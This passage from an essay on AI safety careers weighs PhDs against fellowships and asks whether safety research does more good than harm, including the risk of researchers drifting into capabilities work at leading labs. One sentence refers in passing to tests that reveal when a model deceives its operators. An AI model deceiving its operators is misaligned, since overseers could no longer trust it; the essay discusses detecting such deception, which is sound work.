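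*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used a different test and found a similar result. Its researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise reports in its *Technical primer* of November 30, 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, although agents now write code and run experiments.

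The two tests cover only three papers, and models have improved since. Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. So the tests show which skills were scarce in 2026, but not whether they will still be scarce when a new PhD student graduates.

For now they favour training in judgement over training in execution. A good PhD gives far more practice in judgement than a three-month fellowship, which some of the employers MATS interviewed found too short to show who could work independently. But the choice of supervisor matters, because the same employers gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since every professor praises their students, and much more to references from safety researchers they knew. A student whose supervisor has no links to the field may spend five years on a PhD without earning such a reference.

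People can also try the work without a PhD. Most programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning, so a fellowship is a sensible first step for most people who are unsure. A PhD still makes sense for someone who wants to lead research and can start useful safety work in the first year. Epoch plans to repeat its test on papers newer than each model, which would show whether the advantage of human judgement is shrinking. Comparing fellows with and without PhDs several years later would show whether the degree gives people that judgement.

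### Does the work do more good than harm?

Some critics think the field has already done harm on balance. This is true of technical research only if safety work speeds up AI development, the faster pace is dangerous, and the danger outweighs any protection the research provides.

Safety work could speed up AI development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably removes some risks and also makes the model easier to sell. MATS's interviewees described engineers at leading companies who must add a safety measure without weakening a model's coding or accuracy, so the engineers' work is partly ordinary product work. 80,000 Hours adds that people who warn about AI's power may also speed up development by drawing attention to its economic potential.

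Whether a faster pace is dangerous depends on how well society can keep up. The AI Security Institute warns that automated research could advance AI faster than anyone can measure its abilities, assess the risks and test safeguards. Someone who expects few serious risks, or who thinks delay leads to more deaths than it prevents, would reject this step in the argument and therefore the whole objection.

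There is least evidence on whether safety researchers protect people more than they harm them. 80,000 Hours notes that the AI industry is growing even faster than the safety field in both money and staff. Companies would therefore probably soon find many of the same improvements without safety researchers' help, which reduces the harm those researchers can do. But the industry's faster growth also makes it harder for them to protect anyone, so it doesn't show that their work does more good than harm.

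In a brief reply to the critics, 80,000 Hours accepts that someone who thinks most current safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid fieldbuilding, but adds that they could support the particular work they think is good, as it has seen many critics of mainstream AI safety do. That is reasonable advice, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because it gives no way to tell the good work from the bad. A technical researcher can usefully ask who would use a result first. A test that reveals when a model is deceiving its operators helps regulators as well as developers, while a cheaper training method mostly helps developers.

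A milder objection is that the research achieves little. Good methods may be too hard to find. Hernandez worries that companies' incentives may lead them not to use the methods that do work. Even if researchers completely prevented AI systems from seeking power, other dangers would remain, including misuse by governments, which 80,000 Hours thinks could threaten humanity's survival. If these doubts are right, the main loss is the good a researcher could have done elsewhere. That loss is large for someone who would be excellent in policy or biosecurity, but small for someone who would otherwise build advertising software.

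People disagree most about safety jobs at the companies building the most capable AI. The best argument for taking one is that, according to MATS's interviewees, nobody outside these companies can study how to put safety measures into their live systems. The argument against is that a safety researcher lends the company skill and a good reputation, and may drift into making its models more capable, as Rogers-Smith feared.

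The available figures suggest that drift happens but is not the usual outcome. Replying to a question under the post on fellowship alumni, Clay estimated that 4.5% of them, around 30 people, worked at the leading companies outside the explicit safety teams. That could overstate drift, because some of them may do security or policy work, or understate it, because people on safety teams may also do work that improves the product. In an older survey, MATS found three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns most of what it knows, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve safety.

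If a capable runner-up would otherwise take the job, refusing it does little to slow the company, and accepting it adds little safety. The case for accepting is strongest when the person would notice or report a problem that the runner-up would not, and the company would act on it.

Fellowships could show how often people drift by publishing which teams their alumni work on several years later. Outsiders have a harder time learning whether company safety teams change what their employers do. The most persuasive evidence would be cases where a team's findings delayed a release or led the company to give up something profitable.
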